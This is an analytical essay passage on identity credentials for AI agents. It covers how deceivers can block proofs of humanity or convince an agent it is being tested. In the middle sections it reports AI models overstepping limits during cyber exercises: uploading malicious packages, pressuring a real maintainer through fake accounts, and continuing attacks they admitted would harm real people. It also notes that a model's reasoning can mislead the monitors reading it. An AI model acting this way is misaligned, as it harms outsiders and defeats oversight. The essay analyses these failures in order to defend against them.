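Nobody can prove that they lack a credential, because anyone who has one can withhold it, and their messages will then look the same as those of someone who never had one. The agent can't tell from a missing proof alone whether it is dealing with a machine, a person who never enrolled, or a person whose proof somebody has blocked.

A deceiver could keep Ana from proving she is human, then tell the agent that she is a bot. A relative who controls her phone could stop her from using her credential, a company that relays her messages could remove the attached proof, or somebody could report her credential stolen so that the issuer revokes it. A signature doesn't help, because it exposes changes to a message but not the removal of the whole message. The deception becomes more persuasive as more people get credentials, because a missing proof is then stronger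 evidence that Ana is a bot, as the earlier calculation showed.

Web browsers have had a similar problem. An attacker between a browser and a website could remove the offer of an encrypted connection, and the browser would connect without encryption. Browsers now remember which sites require encryption and refuse to connect to them without it. A bank could likewise record that Ana normally presents a proof. If one didn't arrive, the bank's software would report an interruption and contact her another way, instead of leaving the agent to guess that she was a machine. This works only for customers the bank already knows. A helpline that takes anonymous messages has no such record, so it can't tell a blocked proof from one that never existed.

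The same gap lets a person pose as a machine. A human who wants access to a service meant only for AI agents can write the messages an agent would send and withhold their proof-of-humanity credential.

### Persuading the agent that it is in a test

An agent may also accept that the proof is valid and conclude that the proof is part of a test. Let $t$ be the agent's estimate that it is in a test, before it sees any proof. Let $q_t$ be the chance that a test would include a working proof, and $q_r$ the chance that a real conversation would. Once a valid proof arrives, the estimate should become

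$t\,q_t / (t\,q_t + (1 - t)\,q_r)$.

Suppose the agent's estimate of the probability that it is being tested, $t$, is 10%, and half of all real customers show a proof. A valid proof lowers the estimate to about 1% if only 5% of tests include one, but leaves it at 10% if half of tests do. Developers who want realistic tests will include proofs as soon as real customers use them, so a proof will gradually become weaker evidence that a situation is real. Issuers couldn't prevent this by refusing to certify invented people, because the agent sees only a report from other software that the check succeeded, and a simulation can produce the same report.

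Models already reason in this way about other cryptographic evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. In one excerpt, Anthropic's Mythos 5 examined the certificate of the software site GitHub, found it genuine and concluded that the site was real. In another, it dismissed the certificate as part of the simulation. A different Anthropic model, Opus 5, considered whether the "ok" from its certificate check had itself been made up. These suspicions were correct because the exercises were simulated, but an agent could have the same suspicion when dealing with a real customer. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often its models showed suspicion of being in a simulation during real internal use.

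Telling a model that its users are real may not convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models told in their instructions that they were deployed often still judged that they were being evaluated. The style of the messages could outweigh the instructions. In the belief-poisoning study, too, a corrupted profile overrode later statements that the other side was human.

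It is hard to predict how an agent will behave if it believes it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because simulated actions have no consequences. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, compared with 39% of the others. But one model carried out a pour after reasoning that it was in a simulated test, that refusing might be correct, and that the test "probably wants the pour done".

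This sort of belief has already led AI models to harm real systems, even though nobody was deceiving them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

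### When the truth makes no difference

Anthropic at first thought these models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief. If so, stronger proof that the targets were real might not have stopped them. AISI's study of another incident tests this directly.

In July 2026 AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. The model instead submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real" but still treated its developers as part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment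 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

In October, Järviniemi and colleagues reported replaying the episode without internet access. During a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into notes and continues from those. The researchers took the notes from just before the malicious code went out and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person, was outside the exercise and would suffer real consequences. They then let Mythos 5 continue, with simulated responses to its actions.

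The agent still attacked in all 25 runs when given all 16 truthful clarifications. Yet when the researchers paused to ask, it answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, after only about four clarifications. Adding a section headed with an instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to three of 25 runs.

The notes still listed the attack among the next steps, so the model was resuming a half-finished plan with contradictory information. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that instructions about scope would usually come from the user or the system prompt, where a model might give them more weight. But Mythos 5's explanations suggest that it was not weighing the evidence fairly. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that he must be simulated because a proper exercise would never target a real outsider. That argument assumes the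 attack was part of the exercise. As the attack went on, it said more often that he was simulated, though most of the new evidence suggested he was real.

Other models had the same problem to a lesser degree. Six of the seven in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never did, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. In the 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in at most 8% each.

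These were hacking exercises that rewarded persistence, so the rates are weak evidence of how an agent that answers bank customers would behave. But they do show that correctly believing who it is dealing with helps an agent only if it acts on that belief. Even if a protected field records that Ana is a real person, and the agent says so when asked, it can still treat her as fictional.

Whether an action was permitted seems to have mattered more to the agents' behaviour than whether the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues' explicit prohibition worked in 22 of 25 runs, while the facts alone had worked in none. Anthropic found something similar with Opus 4.7, which correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. This is another reason to have a gateway enforce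 the result of a credential check, as in the previous section, instead of leaving the agent to act on it.

### Do partial defences still raise the cost?

A defender of credentials could reply that no lock stops every burglar, and that making deception more expensive is worthwhile. How well this works depends on the deception. Let $G$ be what an attacker gains from one success, $q$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $c$ the cost of a credential that the attacker loses to a ban after each attempt. The expected profit per attempt is

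$qG - c$.

Suppose a rented credential costs 30 dollars. A fraudster who wants a false refund of 20 dollars will lose money even if the agent is fooled every time. A fraudster with a 1% chance of stealing 5,000 dollars still profits, but his average gain per attempt falls from 50 dollars to 20. He also needs a new person's credential each time, so he can't make a million attempts overnight. Credential checks are therefore a strong defence against mass fraud.

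Asking for a credential protects the bank less if it also makes the agent more trusting. If the thief's chance of success rose from 1% to 1.6%, his average profit per attempt would be the same as before the bank asked for credentials. At 2%, it would be higher, at 70 dollars. TrustFork suggests this effect is worth measuring, but gives no figure for human credentials.

An agent that checks credentials can still be deceived by someone who blocks a proof of humanity or persuades the agent that it is in a test, because neither deception requires a credential.

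### Safeguards that do not depend on who is there

Another defence is to limit the damage an agent can do, no matter what it believes about its counterpart. A bank can cap every transfer and delay large ones. A company can physically isolate an agent that works on simulated systems from real ones. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI's security team discovered the incident from unusual data leaving its systems, so the team did not have to rely on the model's own account.

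Monitoring works better when it doesn't depend on the agent's own account. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. An agent can thus pass a false belief on to the software supervising it. Fresh instances of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence one piece at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that it was real.

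In TrustFork, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when contradicting evidence led to a correction before the first action, and in 56.5% when the correction came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases. Yet forcing a check before each change barely affected terminal harm in the defence test, and in OpenCode it increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. The check was least useful in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator seldom received a safer answer to compare with the risky one. A fixed limit on transfers avoids this weakness because it doesn't require anyone's judgement.

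Such safeguards also restrict honest people. A cap that limits a thief to 500 dollars also stops Ana from paying a 3,000-dollar bill, so the bank has to allow exceptions, and it needs to know who she is before granting one. Identity checks and fixed limits therefore work best together, because the limits still restrict the damage when the check is wrong or the agent ignores it.

Neither limits on actions nor the gateway in the previous section can make an agent take a caller's distress seriously. The company could use separate software to look for signs of an emergency and send those conversations to staff, whatever the agent has concluded about the caller. Staff would then spend some time on tests and pranks, and someone would have to be on duty at night.
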